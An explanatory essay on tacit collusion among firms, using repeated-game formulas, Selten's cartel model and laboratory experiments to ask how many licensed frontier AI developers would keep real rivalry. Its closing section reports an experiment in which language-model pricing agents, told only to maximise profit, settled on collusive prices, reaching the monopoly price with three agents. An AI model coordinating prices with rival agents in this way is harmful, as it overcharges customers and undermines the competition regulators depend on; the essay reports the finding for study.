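# Tacit collusion and the number of licensed AI developers needed for rivalry

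## Tacit collusion and the proposal to license a few AI developers

Tacit collusion occurs when rival firms compete less hard on price or other terms than they otherwise would, without ever agreeing to do so. Each firm holds back because it expects the others to retaliate if it competes harder. Economists study tacit collusion mainly in markets with few sellers, and competition authorities look for it when two of those sellers want to merge. It matters for artificial intelligence because some proposals would let only companies with a government licence build the most capable systems. Those companies would probably be few, and the public would depend on rivalry among them to keep prices down, quality up and their power in check.

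The word "collusion" is a little misleading because in law it usually means an agreement. Firms that reach an agreement by meeting or exchanging messages form a cartel, which antitrust law usually forbids. Economists call this explicit collusion. Tacit collusion can lead to the same prices as a cartel with no meeting or message for a prosecutor to find. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) concede that "tacit coordination" might be the better term for lawyers in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission's competition department.

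A few firms can also charge high prices without either kind of collusion. If two companies sell somewhat different AI models, and many customers have built their software around one or the other, each company has ordinary market power. It can price above its costs because a slightly cheaper rival will not draw those customers away. Ordinary market power differs from tacit collusion in what a firm would do if it knew that its rivals would never react. A firm with ordinary market power would keep its price, which already earns it the most, while a tacitly colluding firm would cut its price at once. Rivalry means only that each firm sets its price, release dates, safety effort and terms of access in its own immediate interest, without fear of retaliation, so prices can still be high.

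### How retaliation keeps a price high

Suppose two sellers offer an identical product and have identical costs. If they competed only once, each would undercut the other until the price fell to cost and neither made a profit. Suppose instead that they compete every period, where a period is the time one seller needs to notice the other's price and respond. If both charge a high price, they split a profit of 100 equally each period. Either one can cut its price slightly, win every customer and take the whole 100, but only for one period. From the next period on, the other seller drops its price to cost, and both earn nothing.

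Whether the high price lasts depends on how much the sellers care about later profit. The discount factor, written δ, is the value today of one unit of profit earned in the next period. A seller with a δ of 0.9 counts 100 in the next period as 90 today, and 100 in the period after that as 81. For each seller, keeping to the high price is worth

50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50 / (1 − δ)

while undercutting is worth 100. The seller therefore keeps to the high price if 50 / (1 − δ) is at least 100, which means that δ must be at least 1/2. With a δ of 0.6, holding the price is worth 125 and the seller leaves it alone. With a δ of 0.4 it is worth about 83, and the seller undercuts. Economists call the dividing value the critical discount factor, δ*. The higher it is, the harder it is for collusion to last, and it rises as more sellers share the same profit.

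A δ of 1/2 is a low threshold. For a firm that faces no risk and can borrow freely at an interest rate R per period, δ equals 1 / (1 + R), so a δ of 1/2 corresponds to interest of 100 per cent per period. If rivals respond to a price cut within a month, hardly any solvent company is that impatient. The size of the market does not affect the threshold, because replacing 100 with 100 billion increases both sides of the comparison in proportion.

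In this example, no collusion can last when δ is below 1/2, and above 1/2 the sellers can sustain any price up to the monopoly price. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that this sharp cutoff belongs to the simple case. More generally, there is a middle range in which more patient firms can sustain higher prices. The more important caution for policy is that a δ above the threshold shows only that collusion could last. Two patient sellers may just as well keep competing, and the theory does not predict which will happen.

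Retaliation in the example is only a return to normal competition. Firms can retaliate more harshly by fighting a temporary price war that pushes profits below the normal level, or by targeting the offender alone. In the European case Compagnie Maritime Belge, shipping companies were accused of chartering "fighting ships" to compete head to head with a single target's vessels.

To deter deviation, any retaliation must meet two conditions. It must cost the deviating firm more than that firm gains by deviating, and the other firms must want to carry it out once the deviation has happened, because otherwise the threat isn't credible. These conditions can conflict. A threat to return to normal competition is credible, because once one seller prices at cost, the other can do no better than match it. But where normal competition still leaves every firm a decent profit, that threat may be too mild.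 A price war hurts the deviating firm more, but it also hurts the firms that wage it, so they need a long-term reason to go through with it, such as the prospect of high prices afterwards.

### Who has proposed licences

Licensing entered the American debate over AI in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress to give an agency the power to issue and revoke licences. Microsoft followed with a blueprint for licensing "highly capable" foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. It suggested computing power as a provisional test of which models needed a licence. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, included licensing in his legislative framework and discussed it with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The news site Axios reported that IBM and Google preferred to rely on existing agencies, and that Stability AI, a smaller developer,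 was wary of a line that let "a handful of firms" continue cutting-edge research while others dropped out. Hawley said that a regime only the major companies could comply with would defeat the purpose.

Later proposals have varied between licensing companies and approving models. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, Hawley's 2025 bill would require federal review of the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, incident reporting and evaluation gates before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such a gate amounts to approving a model, regardless of which company built it.

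Two proposals from the left of Congress come closer to a true licence. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Companies would then need government authorization to develop or distribute advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the agency's head could change the threshold for "advanced" as the technology progresses.

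Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework for AI companies modeled on bank regulation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has endorsed the idea, comparing AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators.

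None of this is law. Jayapal's framework is not yet a bill, and the Sanders and Casar bill was still in committee in the autumn of 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form any federal effort on AI will take.

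As described, the proposals set conditions for getting a licence but do not fix the number of licences. Few companies can pay to train frontier models, and fewer still could also meet demanding conditions, so licensing would probably leave only a few developers at the frontier. A government could end up with two licensed companies, or six, without having chosen either number.

### The middle way and its dependence on rivalry

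Some writers on AI governance would put the most advanced work into a single project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours an international project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Its main hesitations include that such a project might be more bureaucratic and concentrate more power than well-regulated private development. Advocates of open development instead want many developers and published models that anyone can study and run. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the fast.ai website, warned that frontier regulation would shut out all but a few companies. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, reject the choice between a few powerful laboratories and open models without adequate oversight.

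Licensing a few companies looks like a compromise, because a regulator can inspect a handful of developers more easily than thousands, and no single company controls the whole technology. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes the economic part of this argument. Competition gives each project a strong reason to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices, while regulation could temper the race between them. A government could order a single project to open its services to outsiders, but a later government could withdraw the order, whereas competing companies would still have to sell to survive.

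That reasoning depends on the companies behaving as rivals. Owen Cotton-Barratt examined the dangers of one dominant AGI project and thought that having several could ease many of them, because the projects would compete to sell their services and could punish any project that acted badly. But he also worried that a small number of projects might collude, and so bring back something like the concentration that having several was meant to avoid. He imagines projects punishing both a wrongdoer and any project that fails to join in the punishment, but companies able to do that could also sustain collusion by punishing a rival that cut its prices.

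Similar companies could all overcharge or hold back their best models, even though any one of them could start selling at a decent price. As the two-seller example shows, doing so is profitable only if the profit a company makes before the others respond exceeds what it loses afterwards.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), also leaves the number of companies open. It proposes that corporations with shareholders around the world develop AGI under rules set by a host government. In one version, OGI-1, there is a single lead company, which the government might subsidise and might allow to buy its competitors without antitrust enforcement. In the other, OGI-N, there are several companies, which is closer to present conditions. Bostrom does not choose between them. He notes that with several companies, if one withholds a product it thinks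 harmful, another may supply it, and that competition may reduce profits substantially. Anyone who wants the lead developer to have real influence over how AGI is used therefore has a reason to prefer one company, or very few.

Both effects depend on rivalry. If the companies in OGI-N colluded tacitly, they would keep more of the profits and regain some of the power to withhold. The arrangement would then become more like OGI-1, even though it still had several companies.

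### What AI developers could compete or collude on

The theory applies most directly to price. AI developers sell monthly subscriptions, charge businesses for each unit of text a model processes, and bid for large contracts. A seller can cut a price overnight and raise it again later, and its rivals can match each change. The same logic applies to bidding, although the customer has some control over what rivals learn. Ivaldi and colleagues note that sealed bids give rivals less information than an open auction, unless the buyer publishes the bids afterwards.

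The theory of tacit collusion applies less neatly to computing investment. Companies would collude by building fewer data centres than they would under competition, which would keep capacity scarce and prices high. But they make these investments in infrequent bursts, and once one company has built, the others have to take its capacity as given. The economist Kai-Uwe Kühn, analysing a merger in the paper industry, showed that companies cannot collude on capacity when demand is constant and plants never wear out. When demand grows or equipment ages, companies invest repeatedly, which makes retaliation possible. Both conditions are present in AI. Under these conditions, the chance to build first has an ambiguous effect on collusion, because it makes deviation more tempting but also gives rivals a way to retaliate.

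Long contracts also make tacit collusion harder, because a company committed to buying computing capacity cannot easily join a tacit pattern of holding capacity back. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, cites reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable.

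AI developers compete most visibly on release timing. Under tacit collusion, each would hold back a finished model for as long as the others did the same. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. *‘Beyond our control’* in The Business Times reports that he considers this a substantial delay because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay gives some idea of how far a company could fall behind by waiting when its rivals do not. It is not evidence of collusion, since Amodei announced it openly and gave safety as the reason.

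With safety effort, it is harder to say which outcome the public should fear. Companies might all skimp on expensive testing, each confident that no rival will make it look bad by doing more, or they might all keep up tests that none would pay for alone. As Forethought observes, competition can lower standards, but it can also raise them if customers want safer systems and can identify them. Retaliation is also awkward, because a company that responds to a rival's weaker testing by weakening its own takes on some of the danger itself.

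Terms of access cover who may use the strongest models, for what purposes, and whether customers may adapt them. Developers colluding tacitly could keep their best systems for internal use and sell weaker ones at a high margin. An outsider would struggle to tell this from caution, because a company worried about misuse would also restrict access.

Lobbying is the exception, because companies can pursue a common aim in public and hardly need a tacit understanding. They also compete over the rules. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which a federal judge could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that Anthropic would be subject to those rules too. Developers that lobbied together for costly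 licence conditions could limit the number of their future competitors, regardless of their discount factors.

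## Why collusion becomes harder as firms are added

Two sellers of an identical product can keep their price high if their discount factor is at least 1/2. A third seller raises that threshold because the firms each get a smaller share of the collusive profit. Each firm therefore loses less from retaliation, and it can take more customers from its rivals by cutting its price.

Suppose that n sellers split the profit of 100 equally. Holding the price is worth (100/n) / (1 − δ) to each of them. Undercutting is still worth 100, all of it in one period. A seller therefore holds the price if

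(100/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 100, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

If two sellers split a monopoly profit of 100 equally each period, one that cuts its price gains 50 at once and loses 50 in every later period. With five sellers, it gains 80 and loses only 20 a period. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that if the firms' discount factor were 0.6, two of them could keep the monopoly price, but three would have to sell at cost.

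| Number of firms | Critical discount factor δ* | Highest interest rate per period at which collusion can last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 20% |
| 7 | 0.86 | 17% |
| 8 | 0.88 | 14% |

Each added firm raises δ* by less than the one before. Ivaldi and colleagues calculate that a merger lowers δ* by 25 per cent when three firms become two, by 11 per cent when four become three, and by 6 per cent when five become four. For a government issuing licences, the third would raise δ* by about 33 per cent, the fourth by about 13 per cent and the fifth by about 7 per cent.

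The calculation also holds everything except n fixed. This is artificial in an ordinary market, because the number of firms depends on entry barriers and on how much products differ, which affect collusion separately. A government that capped the number of licences would come closer to this assumption, because it would change n directly.

### When firms choose how much to supply

So far a seller could win the whole market with a tiny price cut, which requires enough spare capacity to serve everyone. An AI developer whose data centres are already full cannot take on a rival's customers, however low its price. Economists often describe such markets with the Cournot model, in which each firm chooses a quantity and the price settles at whatever level sells the total. Kreps and Scheinkman showed that the same outcome can arise when firms set prices, provided they first commit to how much they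 will produce.

Suppose buyers will pay 120 minus the total quantity supplied for each unit, and each unit costs 20 to produce. A monopolist would sell 50 units at a price of 70 and earn 2,500. Two colluding firms would supply 25 units each and earn 1,250 each. If one of them deviates while the other still supplies 25, it earns the most by supplying 37.5 units. The price drops to 57.5 and the deviating firm earns about 1,406. Afterwards both return to choosing quantities independently, and each earns about 1,111.

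The deviating firm has gained 156 once and then loses 139 in every later period, so collusion can last if δ is at least 0.53. For n firms, with demand falling in a straight line like this and equal, constant unit costs, the same comparison gives

δ* = (n + 1)² / (n² + 6n + 1).

This threshold also rises towards 1 as n grows, but more slowly. With eight firms it is 0.72, compared with 0.88 when firms set prices.

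Adding firms makes collusion harder, but less so when firms choose quantities than when they set prices. One reason is that deviating is less profitable. A firm that supplies more pushes down the price of everything it sells, so with eight firms the best deviation multiplies its profit by 2.5, compared with eight for a price-setting firm. The other reason is that retaliation becomes harsher as firms are added, which partly offsets the greater temptation to deviate. A return to independent choices takes away 11 per cent of the collusive profit with two firms and 60 per cent with eight. Price-setting firms with identical products have no such offset, because retaliation already wipes out their whole profit when there are only two of them.

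With two firms, the threshold is slightly higher when firms set quantities (0.53) than when they set prices (0.50), because retaliation is so mild. With three or more firms, the quantity-setting threshold is the lower of the two. Ivaldi and colleagues do not rank the two forms of competition in general, since choosing quantities weakens both the temptation to deviate and the punishment for deviating.

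Firms can also punish more harshly than by returning to normal competition. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a course chapter on implicit cartels, describes a "carrot and stick" strategy for the quantity-setting model. After a deviation, every firm floods the market for one period, then all return to colluding. A firm that refuses to join in the flooding restarts the punishment, so joining in is worthwhile. If production costs are very low, this strategy reduces the threshold to 0.11 for two firms, 0.36 for four and 0.60 for eight. Collusion is easier at every number of firms, but it still becomes harder as firms are added. Cheikbossian and Mahenc (2012) also found that more members make cooperation harder to sustain under such punishments, in a model where one firm stays outside the agreement and does what is best for itself each period.

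### What customers pay without collusion

When firms choose quantities independently, the price stays above cost even without collusion. In the example, the margin over cost with n firms is 100 / (n + 1). At a unit cost of 20, two firms charge 53 and eight charge 31.

| Number of firms | δ* when firms choose quantities | Price without collusion (cost 20, monopoly price 70) | Profit per firm without collusion | Profit per firm at the monopoly price |
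|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 1,111 | 1,250 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 45.0 | 625 | 833 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 40.0 | 400 | 625 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 36.7 | 278 | 500 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 34.3 | 204 | 417 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 32.5 | 156 | 357 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 31.1 | 123 | 313 |

Two licensed developers that did not collude at all could still keep two-thirds of a monopolist's margin. If computing capacity limits what they can sell, a regulator that found no collusion between them would have no reason to conclude that customers were getting a good price. A third firm would lower the price by about 8, a fourth by 5 and a fifth by a little over 3, even if the firms were never likely to collude.

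By contrast, two firms that set prices for identical products and have capacity to spare sell at cost unless they collude, so a third firm adds only protection against collusion. Frontier AI models differ and computing capacity is limited, so some margin above cost is a more realistic benchmark. The size of that margin depends on how readily customers switch and how scarce capacity is, as well as on the number of firms.

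### Agreeing without talking

The formulas assume that the firms already know which price they are meant to charge. A cartel can agree on it at a meeting, but firms that collude tacitly have to find it by watching one another, and they usually settle on an obvious price or division of the market.

Suppose one firm raises its price in the hope that the others will follow, and each of the others has a 90 per cent chance of reading the move correctly. With two firms, the move succeeds 90 per cent of the time. With six firms, all five of the others have to read it correctly, and if they do so independently, the chance of success falls to 59 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate how quickly the risk of a misunderstanding grows as firms are added.

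Firms can also misunderstand what tacit collusion requires of them. In a later version of their report, Ivaldi and colleagues ask what a firm must do to avoid upsetting its competitors. It might have to avoid only price cuts, or product improvements as well, and firms could disagree even about a Christmas promotion. AI developers would face this problem constantly. A company that releases a much better model at the old price has in effect cut its price, but its rivals may see the release as ordinary technical progress.

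Most economists find it plausible that larger groups coordinate less easily, but Ivaldi and colleagues concede that there is little economic literature on this. The support comes more from experiments than from theory. In *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) compared laboratory markets with two, four and six sellers and found that, without communication, pairs colluded more easily than larger groups.

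### Selten's argument that four are few and six are many

Reinhard Selten's *A simple model of imperfect competition* (1973) is the best-known attempt to define where "few" firms ends, and it puts the line at five. That number comes from an argument about whether firms would join a cartel, which does not involve retaliation, so it is not a general limit on collusion, though people sometimes quote it as one.

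In Selten's model, firms move in three stages. First, each firm decides whether to take part in cartel talks, without knowing what the others have decided. Those that take part can then sign binding agreements to limit their output. Finally, all the firms, including those that stayed out, choose how much to supply. Because signatories can't break an agreement, a firm can take advantage of the cartel only by staying out of it.

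The market in the example above has the same form as Selten's, so his comparison can be made with the example's numbers. If all n firms join, each earns an equal share of the monopoly profit, 2,500/n. If one stays out, the others still do best by limiting their total supply to 50 units. The outsider then supplies 25 units and earns 625 at a price of 45. With four firms, each also earns 625 by joining, so none does better by staying out. With five, each earns only 500 by joining, so each would rather stay out and let the other four restrict supply.

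With more than four firms, a cartel of all the firms is unstable from the start. Selten's solution treats identical firms identically, so each joins with the same probability. With up to four firms, that probability is 1 and a cartel always forms. With five, each firm joins with a probability of about 0.53, and a worthwhile cartel forms about 22 per cent of the time, usually with one firm outside it. With six or more, the chance is about 1 per cent or less.

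The sharp break at five firms depends on the model's assumptions. Selten expected most markets to have some dividing line between few and many, but he thought different costs or demand could move it. He also noted that with more than four firms there are stable outcomes in which some firms join the cartel and others stay out. He set these outcomes aside because staying out is the better position, and identical firms would have no obvious way to decide which of them get it. Real companies differ in size and history, so they might be able to decide.

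The argument has a further weakness when applied to tacit collusion. Selten's outsider faces no punishment, because the cartel members have bound themselves to their limits. Under tacit collusion, the other firms could respond to an outsider by expanding their own supply, and that threat might lead it to limit its supply too. Five is therefore a poor guide to how many licences would prevent tacit collusion on price. It is more relevant to a binding pacing agreement that developers were free to decline, since a company outside it could gain from the restraint of those inside.

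### Why a low threshold does not predict collusion

Patient sellers may still keep competing, as the two-seller example showed. If a firm expects its rivals to compete hard next month regardless of what it does today, it has no reason to hold back today. When every firm expects this, they all compete, and their expectations prove correct. Game theorists call such an outcome an equilibrium, meaning that no firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Competing in every period is an equilibrium for any number of firms, even above the threshold, where collusive prices are equilibria too.

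Raising the critical discount factor δ* from 0.50 to 0.67 rules out collusion only among firms whose actual discount factor lies between those values. Firms with a discount factor of 0.99 can collude in both cases. Economists often treat a higher δ* as a sign that collusion is less likely, which may be a reasonable rule of thumb, but the model does not imply it.

At ordinary interest rates, the basic formula also permits collusion among implausibly many firms. If n firms sell identical products and compete on price, they can sustain collusion as long as the interest rate per period is no higher than 1 / (n − 1). At 10 per cent a year, that allows 11 firms if they can respond to each other only once a year, 42 if they respond quarterly, and 126 if they respond monthly, though hardly anyone believes that 126 firms could maintain a monopoly price through tacit collusion.

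Something other than impatience must therefore stop firms from colluding. They may fail to agree on a price or to notice a rival's secret discount. Innovation and new entry can also end the profits from collusion, so firms discount future profit by more than the interest rate. Adding firms probably hinders collusion more by making agreement and monitoring difficult than through the formula 1 − 1/n. This makes it hard to derive a precise number of licences, because the formula is the part of the theory that gives exact answers.

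### Whether fewer firms always collude more easily

Preliminary research by Coleff and Rubbini (2025) questions the usual conclusion. They argue that firms can have more reason to collude when there are more of them, because profits without collusion fall faster than collusive profits as firms are added. In the quantity-setting example, moving from independent choices to the monopoly price raises each firm's profit per period by 139 with two firms, 225 with four and 189 with eight. As a proportion of what each firm would otherwise earn, the gain rises from 12.5 per cent with two firms to 153 per cent with eight.

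A larger reward gives firms more reason to try to collude, particularly if trying means paying for a cartel and risking a fine, but it doesn't make the high price any easier to agree on or hold. Two firms that already earn nearly 90 per cent of the collusive profit may not bother, while five or six firms with thin margins have more to gain and may look harder for a way to coordinate.

Prosecuted cartels fit this pattern better than they fit the simple formula. Garrod and Olczak (2016), in *Collusion, Firm Numbers and Asymmetries Revisited*, review American studies in which the median cartel had between six and ten members, depending on the sample. In European Commission cases from 1990 to 2006, the median was five. Small cartels may be harder to catch, but evidence from cartels that were legal at the time also conflicts with the standard prediction.

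Garrod and Olczak argue that two or three similar firms often don't need a cartel, because tacit collusion already gives them most of the benefit with no risk of a fine. Larger or less equal groups need to exchange information to avoid repeated price wars, so they are the ones that form illegal cartels. If this explanation is right, a licensing authority can learn very little from the size of prosecuted cartels about how many firms can collude tacitly, and an absence of cartels among two or three developers would be weak evidence of rivalry.

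Limited capacity can even reverse the effect of adding firms. Consider a market of 100 customers, each willing to pay up to 1 for a single unit, served by firms whose total capacity is 120. Assume production costs nothing and everyone sees a price cut at once. Two equal firms can serve 60 customers each, but they sell to only 50 each when they collude. A firm that undercuts sells to 60. After collusion breaks down, each can still count on earning about 40, because its rival has no room for the remaining 40 customers. The threshold is (60 − 50) / (60 − 40), or 0.5.

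If the same capacity is divided among four firms, with 30 each, a colluding firm sells to 25 customers and a deviating one to 30, so cheating still increases sales by only a fifth. But the other three firms can now serve 90 customers, which leaves a punished firm with only 10. The threshold falls to 5/20, or 0.25. Relative to their size, smaller firms gain no more from cheating but lose more when punished, because their rivals' combined capacity is larger.

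This matters for AI because a government could issue more licences without adding computing capacity. If the new licensees took over part of the existing supply, adding firms might not make collusion harder. But the reversal depends on firms being able to see price cuts. When Garrod and Olczak assume that firms cannot observe one another's prices or sales, and that demand fluctuates, dividing capacity among more firms has an ambiguous effect on tacit collusion. A firm that sells less than expected then cannot tell whether a rival has undercut it or demand has fallen, and with more firms the resulting price wars can become longer and more frequent.

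## Laboratory markets with two, three, four and more sellers

In theory, almost any number of firms can collude if they are patient. To find out how many actually do, economists run experiments in which volunteers, usually students, act as sellers. They choose prices or quantities on a computer each period and receive their profits in cash. Because the experimenter sets the costs and demand, she knows exactly what the price would be without collusion, which nobody can observe in a real market.

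In *Two are Few and Four are Many* (2001, journal version 2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler reviewed earlier quantity-setting experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five sellers under the same rules. They compared total output with the amount the sellers would produce if each maximised its own immediate profit. Output below that amount keeps the price up and is a sign of collusion. Pairs colluded to some extent, and groups of three produced roughly the non-collusive amount. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some produced so much that the price fell nearly to cost. The paper's title plays on Selten's claim that four firms are few.

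Experiments differ in their costs and demand, so comparing them requires a common scale. Horstmann (2016), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries*, uses a ratio:

degree of collusion = (observed price − non-collusive price) / (monopoly price − non-collusive price)

A score of 0 means no collusion, and 1 means the monopoly price. In the earlier quantity-setting example, the non-collusive price is 53 with two sellers and 40 with four, so a price of 60 would score 0.4 with two sellers and 0.67 with four.

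Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, pooled the earlier experiments and added two of their own, with 368 participants. They conclude that collusion declines from two sellers to three and again from three to four. But Horstmann's earlier dissertation, which also combined a pooled analysis with two experiments, found that groups of three and four were equally competitive. According to Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, the 2018 article's pooled data show a gap between pairs and larger groups, while the difference between three and four sellers appears in its own two experiments. The evidence that a third seller reduces collusion is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a fourth reduces it further.

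Price-setting markets show a similar pattern. Hanaki and Masiliūnas list five studies, published between 1963 and 2012, in which pairs competed less and earned more than groups of three or four. In the most recent, Fonseca and Normann's *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012), two, four, six or eight sellers offered identical goods, which cost nothing to produce, to 300 simulated customers. Each customer would pay up to 100 for one unit, and the cheapest seller served them all. The average price was about 50 with two sellers, 6 with four, and almost zero with six or eight.

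Impatience cannot explain the low price with four sellers. After the first 20 periods, the market had a 5/6 chance of continuing each time, which works like a discount factor of 0.83. Four sellers need a discount factor of only 0.75, from the formula 1 − 1/n, to sustain a price of 100. Sellers also could not hide discounts, because they all saw every price at the end of each period.

### Why adding sellers lowers the price

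An extra seller complicates coordination and also changes how much each of the others can gain by colluding. Hanaki and Masiliūnas separated the two effects. In the earlier quantity-setting example, the extra profit per period from colluding is 0.89 times the one-off gain from the best deviation with two sellers, and 0.64 times with four. Larger groups in an ordinary experiment therefore have a weaker incentive to collude.

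Changing the profit formula so that each seller's profit depended on the average output of its rivals, instead of their total output, kept the ratio at 0.64 for two, three and four sellers. The number of sellers then made no difference to average output or profit, although it did under the usual formula. Choices did vary more in smaller markets, with more that looked collusive and more that looked competitive.

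This suggests that a newly licensed developer reduces collusion mainly by competing for the existing developers' customers. If a fourth licence went to a company that sold only to hospitals, for example, the other three would have much the same incentives as before.

Adding sellers can even raise prices. In a common model, some customers compare every price and others buy from one seller regardless. As sellers are added, each has less chance of being the cheapest, so it may give up on the customers who compare prices and charge its loyal ones more. Orzen (2008), in *Counterintuitive Number Effects in Experimental Oligopolies*, tested a market where theory predicts this effect. Prices were higher with four sellers than with two when participants met new rivals each time and so had little scope to retaliate.

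Orzen found that when the same sellers stayed together, pairs charged substantially more, while groups of four charged about the same as before. The predicted effect disappeared, and by the end pairs were charging more than groups of four. Repeated contact had allowed the pairs to collude. AI developers also have some customers who compare prices and others who have built their software around one model. A rise in list prices after a new developer received a licence would therefore not prove collusion.

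### Markets that run for 1,200 periods

The markets described so far lasted a few dozen periods at most. Daniel Friedman, Steffen Huck and colleagues had groups of two or three participants play for 1,200 periods of four seconds each. The participants did not know how their output affected their profits, but they could see what everyone had produced and earned. The easiest strategy was to copy whoever earned the most. That is the seller who produces the most, as long as the price is above cost, so copying raises output and lowers the price. Markets were very competitive for the first 25 to 50 periods, but then slowly became collusive.

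In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) repeated the experiment at the University of Heidelberg with six pairs and six groups of four. The pairs' average price over the last 400 periods was 41, between the non-collusive price of 34 and the monopoly price of 50.5. Three pairs sustained the monopoly output, and the other three settled near the non-collusive level.

More time did not help four sellers collude, even though they faced the same rivals throughout. None of the groups colluded permanently. One came close to collusion around period 800 but did not stay there, while three others stayed near the output at which price equals cost. Output across the groups fell for about 600 periods and then levelled off. Over the last 400 periods, the groups' average price was 12, well below the non-collusive price of 21.

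Markets with three sellers are the hardest to judge. In short experiments they were near the non-collusive level, but in Friedman's markets, which ran for 1,200 periods, they moved towards collusion. Companies that reviewed their prices monthly would take a century to go through that many periods, whereas software that changed prices daily would take a little over three years.

Faster reactions do not always help sellers collude, though. In another experiment, Horstmann compared two kinds of markets, each with two or three sellers. In one kind, sellers made their choices in 60 separate rounds, and in the other they could change their choices at any moment. Both kinds lasted about half an hour. He expected more collusion when sellers could react immediately, but found less.

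### When sellers can talk

Fonseca and Normann also let their sellers exchange typed messages for a minute before each period. The sellers could discuss prices freely, but their agreements were not binding. Prices were higher in all 24 markets once the sellers could talk.

| Number of sellers | Average price without talking | Average price with talking | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 |
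| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 |

Groups of four gained the most from talking, and pairs gained the least because they already colluded fairly well without it. However, each average covers only six markets, and the gains of groups of six and eight did not differ reliably from those of pairs. Fonseca and Normann advise against treating four as special, but they think the general pattern could explain why prosecuted cartels often have more than two or three members, as Garrod and Olczak also argued.

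Talking did not change the sellers' incentives, so sellers who could not talk must have failed to coordinate on a high price they could have reached. Hanaki and Masiliūnas's result suggests that this failure may have more to do with weak incentives than with group size. Larger groups also recovered from a breakdown less often. After the price fell below 99, pairs returned to 100 in the next period 19 per cent of the time, groups of four 9 per cent and groups of eight 1 per cent.

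The effect of talking also outlasted the conversations. Groups of four that talked only in the first half of the experiment had an average price of 67 in the second half, compared with 6 for groups that had not yet talked. Experience alone did not explain the difference, because groups that never talked still had an average price below 6 in the second half. However, the high prices tended to fall once the conversations stopped.

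AI developers have good reasons to meet, such as sharing test methods or warning one another about dangerous capabilities. Sellers in the experiment could talk about prices directly, so it does not show that these conversations raise prices. But it suggests that the risk from meetings depends on how many companies have licences. Two companies might collude whether or not they met, while four to six would probably compete if they never discussed commercial terms and could lose most of that competition if they did. A regulator relying on rivalry among four or five developers would therefore need to keep prices, release plans and capacity off the agenda from the start, because a later ban might do little once the companies had learned what to expect of one another.

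### AI agents as sellers

Companies have begun to hand pricing decisions to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose a price, observe the result and choose again. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which two to five such agents sold similar products that cost $1 each to supply. The agents ran on a small open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit and gave it a record of past prices, but did not describe demand or tell it to collude. They ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, and counted prices as settled once they had stayed within 5 per cent of one another for 100 rounds.

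Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 22 per cent above the competitive level with two agents, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. They measure all four against the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47. That price falls as sellers are added, so the comparison understates how far the larger groups raised prices. The paper's demand formula gives a separate benchmark for each group:

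| Number of agents | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Degree of collusion | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 0.73 | 195 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 1.00 | 208 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 0.42 | 542 |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 0.26 | never |

Three agents reached the full monopoly price, whereas groups of three students usually do not collude at all in short experiments. The agents' success may be partly luck, because the monopoly price of $2.00 is also an obvious round number to settle on. With four agents the price was much lower and took far longer to settle, and with five it never settled. The price reported for five agents is the lowest offered in the last round, so it may reflect confusion as much as collusion.

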